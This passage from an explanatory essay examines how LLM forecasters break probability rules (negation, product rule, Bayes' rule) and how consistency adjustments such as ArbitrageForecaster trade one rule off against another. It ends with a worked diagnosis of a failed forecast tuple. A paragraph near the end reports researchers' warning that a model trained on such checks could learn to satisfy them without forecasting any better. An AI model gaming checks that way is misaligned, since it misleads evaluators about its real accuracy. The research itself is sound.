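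The pattern doesn't fit o1-mini on forecasting-site questions, where "and-or" had the highest failure rate. Perhaps a reasoning model hedges less, or sometimes answers a joint question by estimating the probability of one event, then of the other given the first, and multiplying. Written reasoning alone isn't enough, because GPT-4o also reasoned in writing and failed two thirds of its product-rule tuples. Paleka and colleagues published the models' reasoning, so someone could count how often each model multiplied.

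### Badly written questions and easy negations

A product-rule tuple contains two questions, the conditional and the joint, whose criteria have to match those of other questions, while a negation pair contains only one. Malformed tuples therefore probably account for some of the difference in failure rates, but they can't account for most of it.

Suppose that malformed tuples always fail, that no negation pairs are malformed, and that GPT-4o fails well-formed product-rule tuples at the same 49% rate as negation pairs. A third of the product-rule tuples would then have to be malformed to produce its 66% failure rate. For GPT-4o-mini, the share would have to be 79%. That is impossible under these assumptions, because o1-mini passed 34% of the product-rule tuples built from the same news questions, so at most 66% can be malformed. If 10% were malformed, a failure rate of 49% would rise only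 to 54%.

Negation may also be easier because it has a shortcut. A model that sees "Will the minister stay in office?" can estimate the chance that she leaves and subtract it from 1. The joint question, when asked in a separate session, has no such shortcut, because the model has to think of splitting it into two parts and do so consistently. The shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because models that used it reliably would almost never fail negation.

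Many 2026 models fail negation in a consistent direction. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 scenarios and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure, which should add up to 100%. The average total was too high for 14 of the models, reaching 116.6% for GLM-4.7-flash, and too low only for Claude Opus 4.6 (94.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (92.3%). GPT-5.4 averaged 110%, the total Paleka and colleagues used to set their tolerance, and six other models averaged more.

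Cho and Koshiyama interpret totals above 100% as optimism, but such totals could also come from a tendency to overrate whichever event the question names. They accept that this describes GPT-5.4-mini, whose forecasts for success and for failure both averaged above 50%.

A model that overrated every named event would fail negation more often than the product rule, the reverse of the usual order. If it added 5 percentage points to each answer, a negation pair of 0.50 and 0.50 would become 0.55 and 0.55, which adds up to 1.10, on the edge of failing. The minister's answers would become 0.35, 0.65 and 0.23. The first two multiply to 0.2275, so the product rule would hold almost exactly. The gap in total probability would be only 0.02, because the benchmark never asks about the opposite of E. A tester whose model fails negation more often than the product rule can check for this by adding up each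 negation pair. If nearly all the totals are above 1, overrating is the cause.

### The reversal curse

The reversal curse, the failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B", may also cause failures on conditional questions. Imran and colleagues report that Fluri and colleagues blamed it for GPT-4's lack of progress on Bayes' rule, which needs a conditional forecast in each direction.

Imran and colleagues object that the curse should also have held back the larger models in their own test. The objection is fair, since that test also needs both directions. But it isn't decisive, because sentences linking famous authors to their styles probably appear in training text in both orders, whereas news reports may link two political events in only one order.

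In any case, the curse is unlikely to explain the failures in the newer benchmark. The product-rule tuple includes no question about E given H, so a model could pass without being able to reason backwards.

GPT-4 failed 59% of Bayes tuples, which may simply reflect a stricter tolerance: the allowed Bayes gap was only a fifth of the allowed negation gap. GPT-4's average negation gap of 0.10 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 per answer, if the errors were independent and normally distributed. For probabilities between 0.3 and 0.5, errors of that size would push between 45% and 65% of Bayes tuples over the tolerance.

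The same calculation for GPT-3.5-turbo, with its average negation gap of 0.34, predicts that about 90% of Bayes tuples would fail when the probabilities are near 0.5, but only 69% did. Its negation errors were so large partly because it sometimes missed the word "not", a mistake it cannot make on Bayes tuples. GPT-4 mostly avoided this mistake, which improved its negation score but not its Bayes' rule score. Imran and colleagues' explanation, that scores based on the size of the error penalise more confident models, could also be partly right. A tester could check this by comparing the spread of the two models' forecasts.

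### Repairing one rule at a time

Negation and conditional consistency might improve together if both came from one coherent view of the future inside the model. Paleka and colleagues' experiment with ArbitrageForecaster bears on this. The system makes a model's linked answers consistent by adjusting them to the prices an arbitrageur would choose.

For negation, the adjustment averages two estimates in log-odds. If GPT-4o-mini gives 0.30 to an early election and 0.80 to no early election, the second answer implies 0.20, and the adjusted forecast is 0.25. One round doesn't guarantee consistency, because a model that negates a question twice may word the result differently from the original, and the new wording may get a different answer. The procedure can adjust the forecast again, using the adjusted forecaster as the new base model.

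The total-probability version instead adjusts the forecast four times, using a different related event each time. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on news questions before adjustment and after four rounds of each kind of adjustment.

| Rule used for the adjustment | Negation failures | Product-rule failures | Average product-rule score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 88% | 0.062 | 0.185 |
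| Negation | 9% | 96% | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 44% | 95% | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 98% | 0.077 | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 53% | 87% | 0.040 | 0.173 |

The negation adjustment nearly eliminated negation failures, but it doubled the average product-rule score. It also made the forecasts less accurate, raising their Brier score. The failure rate on the "and" check, which tests whether the joint forecast is within the possible range, rose from 20% to 65%.

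The most likely reason is that the adjustment pushed joint forecasts up. The opposite of "both happen" is "at least one doesn't happen", which is awkward to word and easy to misjudge. If the model gives it too low a probability, the adjusted joint forecast ends up too high. That would explain why every check containing an "and" question got worse, while total probability, which has none, didn't. It would also explain why failures on the "or" check fell from 13% to 4%, since a higher forecast for "at least one" is less likely to fall below the forecast for either event. Paleka and colleagues report only the size of the errors, not their direction, so this is a guess that could be checked against their released data.

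Adjusting on total probability worked better. The average product-rule score fell by about a third, the three-step failure rate fell from 85% to 74%, and accuracy improved. But the product-rule failure rate stayed at 87%, because the adjustment shrank the gaps without bringing many of them under the tolerance. One would expect this if nearly every tuple has a moderate error in the same direction. The gain in accuracy may have little to do with conditional reasoning, because adjusting on paraphrases, which only averages answers to reworded questions, improved the Brier score almost as much.

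So a forecaster can become consistent on negation while its conditional answers get worse. Similarly, Fluri and colleagues found that their prompt about the opposite question helped GPT-4 on negation but not on Bayes' rule, and raised its strong violations on reworded questions from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Neither experiment changed the model itself. Training on many rules at once might do so, because the easiest way to satisfy them all could be to base every answer on one set of probabilities. Paleka and colleagues expect consistency on a variety of checks to be difficult without a consistent world model, and they suggest sampling checks at random during training to limit the computation. They also warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better, and propose using an adversary to search for new checks the model will fail.

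Training on the conditional checks alone would reward a model that ignores every condition and multiplies its unconditional forecasts, because such a model passes all of them. Training can change these measures a lot, even when it doesn't aim at consistency. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, which had no such aim. The average total of the success and failure forecasts rose by 15 to 41 points in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family.

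Anyone who trains a forecaster on consistency should therefore hold out some checks, including at least one conditional check, and also measure accuracy on resolved questions. Better scores on the trained checks alone are weak evidence that the forecaster has improved.

### Diagnosing a failed tuple

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.40 to a drought emergency by August, 0.45 to the wheat price passing some threshold by December if there is an emergency, and 0.30 to both. By the product rule, the probability of both should be 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. The arbitrage score is 0.02, twice the tolerance.

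The tester first rereads the questions, because the later steps mean little if the questions are about different events. The tester checks that the deadline, the price source and the definition of an emergency are the same in every question, and works out how each question would resolve in a few edge cases.

She asks each question five more times in fresh sessions and averages the answers. If the gap mostly disappears, the forecaster is noisy, and she should use averages or report that single answers are unreliable. Here the averages are 0.41, 0.46 and 0.29, so the gap remains.

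The joint forecast is higher than the product of the drought forecast and the conditional forecast. A drought should raise the price of wheat, so the forecaster could have caused this error either by inflating the joint forecast or by ignoring the drought in the conditional one. The tester asks for the unconditional forecast of a price rise and gets 0.50. This is higher than the forecast given a drought, which suggests the error is in the conditional answer. She should also check the direction of the errors across the whole question set, since one group of related forecasts can't show whether the forecaster makes this mistake regularly.

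She then swaps the order of E and H and asks how probable the emergency is, given that the price passed the threshold. If the answer is 0.58, the reversed product is 0.50 × 0.58 = 0.29, which matches the joint forecast. The forecast that doesn't fit is then the one for H given E, which would need to be about 0.71 to agree with the other averages. If the answer is 0.38, the reversed product is 0.19, which matches the original product, and the joint forecast is probably the one that is wrong. If the reversed product matches neither, at least two answers are wrong.

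She can also reverse the order in which the joint question lists the two events. On the original puzzle, changing the order of the options moved Jev's average probability for the correct answer by 7 points, though it never changed Jev's choice. If a forecaster's joint answer moves that much, it is sensitive to wording, and she should average the two orders before concluding that it handles conditions badly.
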